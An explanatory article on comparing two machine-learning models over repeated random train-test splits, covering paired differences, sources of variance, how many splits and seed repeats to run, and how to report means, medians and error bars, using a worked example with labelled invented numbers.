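# Comparing two machine-learning models across repeated random train-test splits: fixed margins and statistical tests

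## What does a comparison over repeated random splits measure?

Researchers usually compare two machine-learning models by training both on part of a dataset and counting how often each predicts correctly on the rest, the test set. On a small dataset, the result depends a good deal on which cases fall into the test set. Many researchers therefore split the same data at random several times, commonly with 80% for training and 20% for testing, and score both models on every split. To decide whether the gap between the models matters, some use a fixed margin, such as counting a gap under 5 percentage points as a tie, and others run a significance test.

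A model's measured performance can depend heavily on the split. *Comparison of Internal Validation Strategies for Estimating Machine Learning Model Performance*, a study of one-year mortality in liver cancer, repeated the whole model-building procedure on six 80:20 splits of the data. The AUC of one model (a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.731 to 0.892. The first split drawn happened to give results near the top of the range for all three models.

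### The design, step by step

The comparison involves a dataset of n cases and two learning algorithms, A and B. A learning algorithm here means the whole training procedure, including tuning, and a fitted model is the trained predictor it produces from a training set.

1. Shuffle the n cases, put 80% in a training set and 20% in a test set. This is one random split.
2. Train A and B on that training set. If training involves chance, as it does for a neural network whose weights start at random values, train each of them R times with different random seeds. These extra runs are internal repeats.
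3. Score every fitted model on the test set and average the R scores of each algorithm. A's average minus B's average is the paired difference for this split.
4. Put all n cases back together and start again at step 1, until there are K splits.

The headline result is the mean of the K paired differences:

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k, \qquad d_k = \text{(A's average score on split } k) - \text{(B's average score on split } k).$$

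Statisticians call repeated random splitting Monte Carlo cross-validation, and it is named ShuffleSplit in the scikit-learn software library. The better-known K-fold cross-validation divides the data into K parts and uses each part once as the test set, so five folds always mean 20% test sets. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) point out in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* that with independently drawn splits, the test set's size doesn't depend on the number of splits, and a researcher can add splits or stop at any time. The drawback is that some cases are tested more often than others. With ten 80:20 splits, a case is in the test set twice on average, but about 11% of cases are never tested.

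Both algorithms must use the same splits. A test set that happens to contain many hard cases lowers both scores, and the subtraction in step 3 removes much of this shared effect. *Graph as a feature* (2024), which compares classifiers for network data, uses fixed seeds to give every model identical folds, runs each fold three times and averages the results. This is K-fold cross-validation, but the same reasoning applies directly to repeated random splits.

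The number of splits and training runs varies widely between studies. *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018) used 100 random splits with 20 random starts per split, or 2,000 training runs for each model on each of eight datasets. *GREEN* (Paillard, Hipp and Engemann, 2025) compared models of brain recordings over 100 splits with 20% test sets. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) trained seven models on five 80:20 splits.

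### Fitted models and learning algorithms

"A is better than B" can mean that one particular fitted model will make fewer mistakes on new cases than another, or that algorithm A tends to produce better models than algorithm B when given a fresh training set of this size.

*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) illustrates the distinction between evaluating a fitted model and evaluating a learning algorithm with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains a classifier once and ships it in the instrument, so it needs to evaluate the fitted model. A company that sells an email program that learns each user's junk mail ships the learning algorithm. It will never see the models trained for its customers, so it needs to know which algorithm to include.

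Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, put this into formulas. Let the loss be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The error of a fitted model f is its expected loss on a new case (X, Y), and the error of an algorithm is the average of that quantity over all the models it might have produced:

$$\text{err}(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}(f(X),Y)\big], \qquad \text{err}_n(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{err}(f_n)\big],$$

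where f_n is the model that A produces from a random training set of n cases and a random seed. The expectation on the right also runs over training sets that nobody has collected, and that makes it much harder to pin down. With a decent held-out test set it is easy to judge a fitted model, whereas Luo and Barber prove that no test which treats the algorithm as a black box can say much about err_n(A) unless the data are many times larger than n.

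Researchers often make a claim about an algorithm when their evidence is one fitted model on one test set. Luo and Barber's example of such a claim is "Logistic regression performs well on this problem". Shchur and colleagues show that a different split can reverse the ranking of two models. On the standard split of CORA, a network of scientific papers, the model GAT scored 82.8% and the model GCN 81.9%. On another random split of the same sizes, GAT scored 77.9% and GCN 79.0%.

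Repeated random splits compare algorithms rather than individual fitted models. Ten splits with three internal repeats produce thirty fitted models per algorithm. According to Eve and colleagues, their average score is an unbiased estimate of the algorithm's expected performance at the training size of each split, which is 800 for a dataset of 1,000 cases. Anyone who then retrains on all 1,000 has to assume, as Dietterich explains, that the gap between the algorithms changes only slowly with training size. This usually seems reasonable, but in Eve and colleagues' experiments on real data, the ranking could depend on the training size.

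Someone who only wants a single good model to deploy can set aside a test set and compare the two fitted models on it directly, if they have plenty of data. When they have too little data to spare any for testing, Dietterich describes a common approach, which is to find the algorithm that usually does better and trust the model it produces. So with a small sample, even the blood-cell company compares algorithms rather than fitted models.

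The comparison is between whole procedures, so everything that goes into training counts. Eve and colleagues include hyperparameter search (the tuning of settings such as the learning rate), early stopping and the choice of checkpoint, provided they all use only the training part. Beskorovainyi builds the vocabulary of product words from the training part, because a vocabulary built from the full collection would leak information about the test cases. An earlier version of the same study trained two of the neural networks for a fixed eight passes over the data, while every other model ran until it stopped improving. This lowered those two networks' F1 scores, a measure that combines precision and recall, by about 1.5 points each. The difference was enough to change the conclusion, so the earlier result applied only to those networks when stopped early.

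### A running example

This example uses invented numbers to compare two learning algorithms, called models A and B, on a dataset of 1,000 cases. Each algorithm is trained three times on each of ten random 80:20 splits, which makes 60 training runs in all. The scores below are accuracies in %, averaged over the three repeats.

| Split | Model A | Model B | Paired difference (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
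| 1 | 82.5 | 80.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 84.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 78.5 | 79.0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 86.5 | 83.0 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 81.5 | 80.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 84.5 | 78.0 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 86.5 | 84.5 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 84.5 | 86.0 | −1.5 |
| 9 | 82.5 | 79.5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 84.0 | 82.5 | 1.5 |
| **Mean** | **83.9** | **81.7** | **2.2** |

A is ahead on eight splits and B on two. Each test set has 200 cases, so the mean difference of 2.2 points is four or five cases per set.

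*Operational Feature Fingerprints of Graph Datasets via a White-Box Signal-Subspace Probe* (2026) reports paired differences between a new method and a baseline over ten random splits. On a dataset of Amazon computer products, the new method beat the baseline on seven splits, with a mean gain of 1.87 points and differences from −1.01 to +7.55. It also beat the baseline on seven splits of the Cornell dataset, but the differences ranged from −10.81 to +18.92.

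### The statistical terms

The standard deviation of the ten paired differences is 2.29 points, so a single split typically lands a couple of points away from the mean. The standard error describes how precisely the experiment estimates the mean. The textbook formula divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of values, which gives 2.29/√10, or 0.72. That formula assumes ten independent measurements, but two training sets of 800 drawn from the same 1,000 cases share about 640 of them, so 0.72 is too small.

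People often confuse the standard deviation with the standard error, which matters because papers write both as "±". The University of Edinburgh's machine-learning course notes, *w2d error bars*, recommend the standard deviation for showing how much a future fit will vary, and warn that papers are sometimes unclear about which they show. The 2026 checklist for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS asks authors to state which one they report and which source of variation it captures, such as the split or the random starting weights.

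A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, normally that there is no difference. Dietterich's null hypothesis for two algorithms is that, when both are trained on a randomly drawn training set of fixed size, they have the same error rate on a randomly drawn test case. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were true. If the p-value is at or below a cut-off fixed in advance, usually 0.05, researchers call the difference statistically significant.

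Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a small p-value means the data are unusual under the whole set of assumptions, but does not show which assumption is wrong. With repeated splits, independence is an obvious candidate besides the null hypothesis. Beskorovainyi computed p-values and printed them in an appendix, but based no conclusion on them, because five splits of one collection are not five independent replications.

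The p-value is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found such misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

Two numbers describe how well a test works over many uses. Its false positive rate is how often it gives a significant result when the two algorithms are equally good. With a cut-off of 0.05, this should be 5%, but only if the test's assumptions hold. Its power is how often it detects a real difference of a given size. Low power makes well-conducted studies appear to disagree. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if a difference is real and two studies each have 80% power, there is a 32% chance that one detects it and the other does not.

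A 95% confidence interval is the range of differences that a test on the same data would not reject at the 0.05 level. If the assumptions hold, intervals computed this way will contain the true difference in 95% of studies, but this does not mean that any single interval has a 95% chance of containing it. For comparing models, the interval is often more useful than the p-value because it shows how large or small the difference could plausibly be.

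### Three habits, one set of numbers

Suppose the researcher who ran the ten splits uses a 5-point margin. The mean difference is 2.2, so A and B count as tied. The margin doesn't account for how noisy the scores are. Someone who ran only one split and happened to draw split 6, where A leads by 6.5, would have concluded that A is better.

An ordinary paired t test compares the mean of the ten differences with its standard error. It treats the ten overlapping splits as separate experiments, and Dietterich found that it gives significant results far too often when there is no difference. Its p-value of about 0.014 is therefore not reliable evidence that A is better.

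A third person plots the two means with error bars and checks whether the bars overlap. With bars of one standard deviation, A runs from 81.1 to 86.7 and B from 79.0 to 84.4. These overlap, so the person reports no difference. With bars of one standard error, A runs from 83.0 to 84.8 and B from 80.9 to 82.5. These do not overlap, so the person would report a difference. The conclusion depends on the type of error bar, which many figure captions leave out.

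Whether two error bars overlap is a poor guide to whether the difference between the means is significant. Greenland and colleagues give the example of two 95% confidence intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, which overlap although the test for a difference gives p = 0.03. Separate error bars also ignore the pairing. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* offers two rules for judging error bars by eye. Two means from separate groups differ significantly if they are more than about three standard errors apart, and a single mean differs significantly from zero if it is more than about two standard errors away. The means of A and B are about 2.6 standard errors apart, which fails the first rule, but the mean paired difference is about three of its own standard errors from zero, which passes the second. The second rule suits this design better because both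 models faced the same splits, although, like the t test, it wrongly treats overlapping splits as independent.

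## Why do scores change between splits, and how many splits and repeats are worth running?

In the running example, model A led by 6.5 points on one split and trailed by 1.5 on another. The two splits had different training and test cases, and each training run started from new random weights and used its cases in a new order. If the researcher tuned the algorithms within each split, the tuning may also have chosen different settings. Averaging over more runs reduces this noise, but how much depends on what changes from run to run.

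### Sources of variation

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the sources of variation in scores on five tasks. Two were image tasks, two were language tasks for the pretrained model BERT, and in the fifth a small neural network predicted which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source, they trained 200 times, changing only that source. They varied the data with the bootstrap, drawing a training set at random with repeats allowed and testing on the cases that were not drawn.

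Changing the data produced more variance than anything else. Random starting weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as the order in which the algorithm saw the training cases. Across 20 separate searches for good settings with each of three common search methods, tuning caused on average as much variance as the starting weights did. These amounts can't be added to get the total because the sources are not independent. The overall variance was about as large as the typical improvement reported in papers on these tasks.

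A simple formula describes the noise from the test set. If a fitted model classifies a new case correctly with probability p, and its errors on different cases are independent, its accuracy on n test cases follows a binomial distribution with standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Model A averages 83.9% on test sets of 200 cases, so the formula gives a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The measured standard deviation of its ten scores is 2.8 points. Halving this noise takes four times as many test cases. If errors come in clusters, for instance when several cases belong to one patient, the noise is larger than the formula gives. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the formula agreed well with the spread they measured by resampling on their three classification tasks. So most of the variation from changing the data seems to come from the limited size of the test set, and less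 from the changed training set.

Even on a single split, random seeds can make an algorithm appear to differ from itself. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, kept one fixed split for each of seven language tasks, such as finding names in text. They trained the same neural network 100,000 times per task, changing only the seed, then ran a significance test on pairs of the fitted models. Because both models in a pair came from the same algorithm, a sound way of comparing algorithms should find a difference in about 5% of pairs. The test found one in 10.7% to 34.5% of pairs, depending on the task, and the largest gap was 9 F1 points. Picking the best of 50 runs on separate development data before each comparison still left 9% to 29%. The test itself was valid, but it compares fitted models rather than algorithms.

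### Seeds in fine-tuned language models

Recent work on language models often finds large seed effects. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied the seed of its LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights, and kept the data, settings and benchmark fixed. The variance between runs was roughly twice the variance from the limited number of test questions.

This is compatible with the older result because the relative size of seed variance and test-case variance depends on the size of the test set. At 84% accuracy, the binomial variance is about 6.8 squared percentage points with 200 test cases and about 0.7 with 2,000. A seed variance of 2.25 would be a third of the binomial variance with 200 cases and more than three times as large with 2,000. Seeds therefore matter relatively more on large benchmarks, while test cases matter more on the small datasets for which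 people usually run repeated splits.

How much scores vary also depends on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the accuracy of fine-tuned models over five seeds on standard language tasks. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the variance was 18.2, a standard deviation of 4.3 points. On two other tasks, the variance was about 12. No seed did consistently better than the rest, including 42, which some researchers believe is lucky.

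When a researcher fine-tunes a downloaded model, the pretraining seed stays fixed across all runs. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment with seven models that differed only in their pretraining seed, each fine-tuned with 14 different seeds. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in how well the fine-tuned models generalized. If that holds more widely, the results of a comparison that starts every run from one downloaded model mostly reflect that particular model, however many splits or fine-tuning seeds the researcher uses.

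The same study found that neither lucky starting weights nor a lucky data order explained good results by itself. The seed with the best original score did poorly when the researchers combined its starting weights with other data orders, or its data order with other starting weights. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. Each figure comes from only five models, but there is little sign that the two effects add up, so an internal repeat may as well change both at once.

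Fixing the seed does not always remove the noise. *AQLoRA* (2026) reports that the scores of three runs with the same seed had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, against 0.25 for six runs with different seeds, because the training code did not use deterministic GPU routines. Giving both algorithms the same seed does not necessarily make their scores move together either. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), LoRA and full fine-tuning shared 15 seeds, but their scores had a correlation of −0.36, so pairing by seed made the confidence interval wider. Unlike a shared seed, a shared split gives a reason to expect the scores to move together, because both algorithms face the same hard test cases.

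### The part that more splits cannot remove

Suppose a researcher could collect a fresh dataset of 1,000 cases over and over. Let σ² be the variance of the result from a single split over all these datasets. Let τ be the covariance between the results of two splits of the same dataset, which measures how far they rise and fall together from one dataset to the next. The sum of K results has K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of splits, and dividing by K² gives the variance of the mean:

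$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{K^2}\Big[K\sigma^2 + K(K-1)\tau\Big] = \frac{1}{K}\sigma^2 + \frac{K-1}{K}\tau.$$

As K grows, the first term goes to zero and the second goes to τ, which takes more data to reduce. For example, if the 1,000 cases happen to include unusually many that suit model A, most splits will favor A, and averaging ten thousand splits would only measure A's lead on these 1,000 cases very precisely.

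We can't estimate τ from the spread between splits, because whatever the splits have in common shifts all their results together. Eve and colleagues show that the sample variance of the K results has expected value σ² − τ. The results of 100 splits can therefore agree closely even when their mean has a large error.

Nadeau and Bengio suggested in 2003 that τ is roughly the test fraction times σ², an approximation that also underlies the corrected resampled t test. For 20% test sets, the variance of the mean over K splits is then about σ²(0.2 + 0.8/K). That is 0.36σ² with five splits, 0.28σ² with ten, 0.24σ² with twenty and 0.21σ² with a hundred. Adding more splits cannot reduce it below 0.20σ².

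The approximation assumes that a model's losses on the test cases do not depend on which cases it trained on, which is never quite true. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) proves that the approximation is still accurate for large datasets if the algorithm trains by minimizing the same loss that the researcher reports. But most classifiers minimize a smooth loss while the researcher reports accuracy, and the approximation can then be too high or too low.

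### More splits or more repeats?

With R internal repeats on each of K splits, averaging reduces the seed noise by a factor of KR but the noise from the split only by a factor of K. Leaving τ aside, the variance of the mean is

$$\frac{\text{split variance}}{K} + \frac{\text{seed variance}}{K R}.$$

The ten paired differences in the running example have a variance of 5.23. Suppose the seed variance of a single difference, estimated from the three repeats within each split, is 2.25. Averaging three repeats reduces this to 0.75, so the splits account for about 4.5 of the variance in the paired differences. The table compares three ways of using the computing time. The last column uses τ = 1.3, the value implied by the 20% approximation for these data.

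| Design | Training runs per algorithm | Variance of the mean, without τ | With τ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 splits × 3 repeats | 30 | 0.525 | 1.84 |
| 10 splits × 30 repeats | 300 | 0.458 | 1.77 |
| 30 splits × 1 repeat | 30 | 0.225 | 1.54 |

Running ten times as many repeats hardly helps, because it reduces only the seed noise, which was already small. Thirty splits with one run each take the same compute as the first design and more than halve the variance that averaging can remove. But once τ is included (last column), the standard error falls only from about 1.36 to 1.24 points.

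Eve and colleagues used 1,000 simulated regression datasets to compare training each algorithm 20 times on a single split, with different seeds, against training it once on each of 20 splits. The standard deviation of the difference between the average test score and the models' true performance was 1.7 to 2.0 times smaller with 20 splits, for every algorithm they tried. Ridge regression involves no randomness in training, so its 20 runs on one split were identical and the repeats added no information. New splits were also clearly better for a small neural network, even though the seed caused 55% of the noise in its test score.

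Repeats are the only way to measure seed variance, though a few runs on one split are not enough. In *AQLoRA*, one method's variance was 71 times another's after three seeds each, but the ratio fell to 1.9 with a fourth seed and 1.2 with six. Averaging the within-split variance from three repeats on each of ten splits gives a much steadier estimate. Repeats also make sense when each new split requires a lot of work before the first run, usually tuning.

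### Tuning inside each split

The cleanest design repeats the tuning in every split, using only that split's training data, but this can take many times more compute. A common shortcut is to tune once and reuse the settings in all later runs. Bouthillier and colleagues compared the two. Their full procedure used a new search, split and seeds for every run, and 100 runs took 1,070 hours. Tuning once and then doing 100 runs took 21 hours.

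The shortcut has a statistical price. Settings that suit one split and seed particularly well may suit the others less, and every later run inherits them. The runs therefore correlate, and the variance of their mean has the same form as for overlapping splits:

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V,$$

where V is the variance of one run, k the number of runs and ρ their average correlation. If ρ is large, extra runs soon stop helping. Fixing other things, such as the split or the data order, also raises ρ. It makes the runs agree more closely with each other, which looks like precision, but the average is worse because all the runs share the same luck.

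When a researcher tunes once and reuses the settings, the loss of precision depends on what still varies between runs. When Bouthillier and colleagues tuned once and changed only the starting weights, then a common practice, even 100 runs were at best about as precise as two runs of the full procedure, which repeats the tuning each time. Changing only the data made the runs as precise as two to ten full runs. Changing everything except the tuning made them as precise as two to 100 full runs, depending on the task, with no extra computation. So a researcher who can tune only once should at least give every run a new split and new seeds.

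This comparison measured precision only for estimating average performance over splits of the one available dataset. For performance on new data, τ remains even if the researcher tunes in every split. The comparison also doesn't account for test cases influencing the settings when the researcher tunes only once. If the researcher tunes on the training part of the first 80:20 split, about 80% of the cases in each later test set have already been used to choose the settings.

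How many repeats to run when tuning in every split follows from the variance formula. If the tuning takes T training runs per split, the best number of repeats is about

$$R = \sqrt{T \times \frac{\text{seed variance}}{\text{split variance}}}.$$

In one of their experiments, Eve and colleagues tried 12 settings in each split and scored each setting by 3-fold cross-validation within the training part, which takes 36 runs. With a search of that size and the variances above, the formula gives R ≈ 4 repeats per split, and three are nearly as good. Without tuning, it gives less than one, so a single run per split is best. The three repeats in the running example are reasonable if each split includes a search of about that size. Otherwise, the researcher would do better with more splits.

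### What extra splits buy

Eve and colleagues found that adding splits keeps helping beyond five or ten, the point after which the approximation for τ suggests there is little to gain. They measured the sample gain, which is the factor by which the test set of a single split would have to grow for its score to be as precise as the average over K splits.

To measure it, they needed to know how good each fitted model really was. They ran cross-validation on small subsets of two large public datasets, one of tissue scans and one of Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, and set aside 244,912 scans and 600,000 reviews to score every model almost exactly. They repeated this 50 times with different subsets, and used 1,000 repetitions for the simulated data. Each split used 20% of its cases for testing.

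| Algorithm | Data | 5 splits | 10 splits | 20 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | Simulated | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Small neural network | Simulated | 3.3 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| Random features | Simulated | 3.6 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| DenseNet121 | Tissue scans | 4.7 | 5.4 | 7.8 |
| WideResNet101 | Tissue scans | 5.3 | 6.5 | 11.1 |
| BERT | Reviews | 3.7 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Reviews | 3.6 | 8.6 | 11.1 |
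| Qwen3-0.6B | Reviews | 2.9 | 5.6 | 6.1 |

After 200 splits on the simulated data, the gain was about 5 for ridge regression, 10 for the neural network and 15 for random features (ridge regression on inputs that the algorithm transforms randomly in each run). The real-data figures are rough. The 95% interval for WideResNet101 at 20 splits is 7.9 to 16.7, and the paper's own checks suggest that estimates from 50 repetitions tend to be slightly too high.

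BERT's gain of 7.4 means that 20 splits, each with a test set of 250 reviews, were as precise as one test on 1,850 reviews, more than the 1,250 in the dataset. This is possible because the average also smooths out differences between models trained on different splits. If those models all made mistakes on the same cases, 20% test sets would limit the gain to 5, since cross-validation could at best test every case in the dataset. Neural networks trained on different splits often fail on different cases, and part of that noise averages out. Ridge regression barely changes from split to split, so its gain stays below 5.

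This gives a way to predict from a few splits whether more are worthwhile. The researcher takes the cases that two test sets share, about 40 in the running example, and computes the correlation between the two models' errors on them. The average over all pairs of splits, multiplied by the test fraction, is what Eve and colleagues call the redundancy, ω. The gain is then roughly

$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,\omega}.$$

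With a correlation of 0.5 and 20% test sets, ω is 0.1. Twenty splits then give a gain of about 6.9, and no number of splits can give more than 10. With a correlation of 0.9, twenty splits give a gain of about 4.5.

Their rule is to compute the redundancy after three splits, or after five for a less noisy value, and to stop if it is high. They tested it on 12,150 simulated runs with a preregistered design. Among the third of runs with the highest redundancy after three splits, none reached a gain of 10 at 20 splits. Low redundancy predicted a benefit much less reliably, since only 34% of the runs in the lowest third reached a gain of 7. The rule is therefore better at avoiding wasted computation than at predicting a benefit. It works for accuracy but not for AUC, which has no separate error for each case.

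The sample gain also leaves out training instability, meaning how much the true quality of the fitted models varies with the training data. Eve and colleagues subtract each model's near-exact score from its test score, which leaves only the noise from testing. In their experiments, this typically made the covariance between splits ten to a thousand times smaller, so most of τ came from how good or bad the models trained on that particular dataset were. A gain of 11 therefore does not mean that the average score has 11 times less variance as an estimate of the algorithm's performance. The table also covers only the score of one algorithm, not how much extra splits sharpen the estimated difference between two.

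### Independent splits or folds

Researchers can also reduce noise by choosing splits that test the cases more evenly. With ten independent 80:20 splits, about 12% of the cases appear in the test set four or more times. These cases count more in the average, and another set of ten splits would give more weight to different cases. K-fold cross-validation avoids this by testing every case equally often.

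O'Connell and Speiser divide the variance of a cross-validation result into sampling variance, which comes from having this particular dataset, and split noise, which comes from how the data are randomly split. Sampling variance is the same for all designs that train on the same number of cases. With independent random splits, split noise is inversely proportional to the number of splits. In K-fold cross-validation, the largest part of it cancels within a single run because the folds balance each other. If changes in the training set hardly affect performance, the variance is about 40% above the minimum for that training size with ten independent 80:20 splits and about 20% above it with twenty. One run of 5-fold cross-validation gets close to the minimum with five training runs. These results are for large datasets and leave out seed noise.

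On small datasets with unstable algorithms, one run of 5-fold cross-validation still leaves some split noise, so repeating it with new folds helps. Eve and colleagues compared folds with independent splits for three image networks, each with 240 training scans. After five training runs, the gain for DenseNet121 was 6.3 with folds and 3.5 with independent splits. The differences for the other two networks were smaller but in the same direction. After twenty runs, the two designs were about equal. Folds are therefore the better choice when only five or ten training runs are feasible, and with twenty or more the choice makes little difference.

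Eve and colleagues also recommend stratifying, which means giving every test set the same proportion of each class. It takes almost no extra effort. Stratifying had no clear effect for the three networks above on balanced data. A fourth network often failed to learn and gave nearly the same prediction for every scan, so its accuracy depended on how many scans of each class were in the test set. For that network, stratifying halved the variance of a single split's accuracy.

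## Should results be reported as means, medians or paired differences?

Ten splits produce ten scores for each model, and a paper usually has room for one or two numbers. In the running example, the usual summaries differ slightly. The interquartile mean in the last row is the average of the middle half of the values.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Difference between the two summaries | Summary of the ten paired differences |
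|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 83.9 | 81.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Median | 84.25 | 81.5 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| Interquartile mean | 84.0 | 81.55 | 2.45 | 2.25 |

For the mean, the last two columns always match, because the order of adding and subtracting makes no difference:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k-b_k)=\bar a-\bar b.$$

The splits that give the middle scores, and so determine the median, are not the same for both models. A's median is halfway between its score on split 10 and the score it got on both splits 6 and 8. B's is halfway between its scores on splits 5 and 10. The difference of 2.75 between the medians therefore partly compares A on one split with B on another, which the shared splits were meant to avoid. The difference between medians and the median paired difference can even have opposite signs. If A scores 80, 84 and 90 on three splits and B scores 81, 85 and 70, A's median is 3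 points higher, but the median paired difference is −1.

The same thing happens with any summary other than the mean. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) warns of it for the interquartile mean, and *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) for the worst-class score. The safe order is to compute the difference between the models on each split, then summarize those differences.

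The mean and the median paired difference also measure different things. With a mean of 2.2 points, A got 44 more predictions right than B out of 2,000 across all ten test sets. With a median of 2.25, A led by at least that much on half the splits. The mean is more useful to someone for whom every wrong prediction matters.

### One bad split

The argument for the median is that one odd result can dominate the mean. Suppose that on split 4 the tuning had picked an unsuitable learning rate, and all three runs of model A had fallen to 50%. The mean paired difference would drop from 2.2 to −1.45, making B look better, while the median would drop only from 2.25 to 1.75. *Information Limits of Replay-Free Recurrent State Migration* (2026) reports an experiment in which a single seed contributed 95.7% of one method's summed error, so that seed almost entirely determined the method's mean.

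Whether the collapse should count depends on its cause. If the disk filled up, the researcher should rerun the split, whichever summary they prefer. But if A fails on one training set in ten, those failures are part of A's performance, and the median may not reflect them. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports rare catastrophic failures of DQN, a well-known game-playing algorithm, in nearly every environment tested. In a simple task called Cliff World, some DQN agents got stuck in a corner in every episode and never learned to find the goal. Removing those agents as outliers would ignore a shortcoming of the algorithm.

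The median is less precise than the mean when there are no outliers. If ten independent differences come from a normal distribution, the variance of their median is nearly 40% larger than that of their mean. Using the median then loses about as much precision as discarding three of the ten splits and averaging the other seven.

### The interquartile mean

A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, proposed the interquartile mean for reinforcement learning, where researchers train an agent on dozens of games with only a few runs per game. It pools the scores from all runs on all games, drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest.

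The mean and the median both have a clear weakness when used to summarize scores across games. Researchers rescale scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is an average human, and two algorithms scored above 50 on a single game, which dominated their means. The median would not change even if an algorithm scored zero on nearly half the games. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 games and repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs from the results. They concluded that reliable comparisons of medians would take 50 to 100 runs, when most papers had used three or five. The interquartile mean could detect a given improvement with far fewer runs.

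It has since become a standard tool in the field. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers it, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses it on Atari games because a few unusually good runs can inflate the mean. Outside the field, *KernelGenBench* (2026), a benchmark of low-level code written by language models, defines it as one of three ways to average speed-ups, but its main tables use the geometric mean.

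Trimming can also make an unstable method look better than it is. *SUN* (2026) compares methods that choose which goals an exploring agent should pursue. One variant collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes. It ranked second by the interquartile mean, which trimmed those seeds, but fifth by the median on one measure. Researchers in this field usually take the median of per-task averages, so a collapsed seed still lowers its task's average.

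For ten splits of one dataset, there is little reason to prefer the interquartile mean. The scores are all on one scale, so no single task can dominate the average, and trimming discards half of a small sample. A quarter of ten is also not a whole number, so the result depends on how the trimming is done. Dropping two values at each end and averaging the other six gives 84.08 for model A, while giving half weight to the third and eighth values gives 84.0. The mean paired difference is the better main result, with the median beside it as a check. If the two are far apart, the reader should look at the individual splits.

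### What "±" can mean

The number after the "±" can be at least three different things. For the running example they are:

| Number after "±" | Model A | Model B | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2.79 | 2.67 | 2.29 |
| Standard error | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.64 |

The last two rows are too small here, because they treat overlapping splits as independent.

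Reports of model results differ in how they show uncertainty. The graph-data paper *Operational Feature Fingerprints* prints standard deviations. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) shades 1.96 standard errors over 20 runs. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, by statsforevals, says the error bars that AI developers post on social media are almost always standard errors. A bar of one standard error covers the true value only about 68% of the time, even when all the assumptions hold, so a reader who takes it for a 95% interval will think the result is about twice as precise as it is.

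The standard deviation can be calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs, or by that number minus one, before taking the square root. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) states that it uses the number of runs. The choice hardly matters with ten splits, where A's standard deviation would be 2.64 instead of 2.79, but with three runs it makes the standard deviation 18% smaller.

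The term "95% interval" is ambiguous too. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways researchers might compute one from cross-validation results. An interval built from the standard error is too narrow, for the reason above. An interval from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the individual results is too wide, because it describes single splits rather than their mean. In the running example, the first interval is 0.6 to 3.8 points, which excludes zero, and the second is about −1.3 to 5.9, which includes it.

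Symmetric error bars can also extend beyond the possible range, as in an accuracy of 98 ± 3%. Under the NeurIPS checklist, as printed in *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026), authors should avoid this.

### Why paired differences vary less

The standard-deviation bars for A and B, 83.9 ± 2.8 and 81.7 ± 2.7, overlap, but separate bars leave out how the two models' scores move together. The variance of a difference is

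$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

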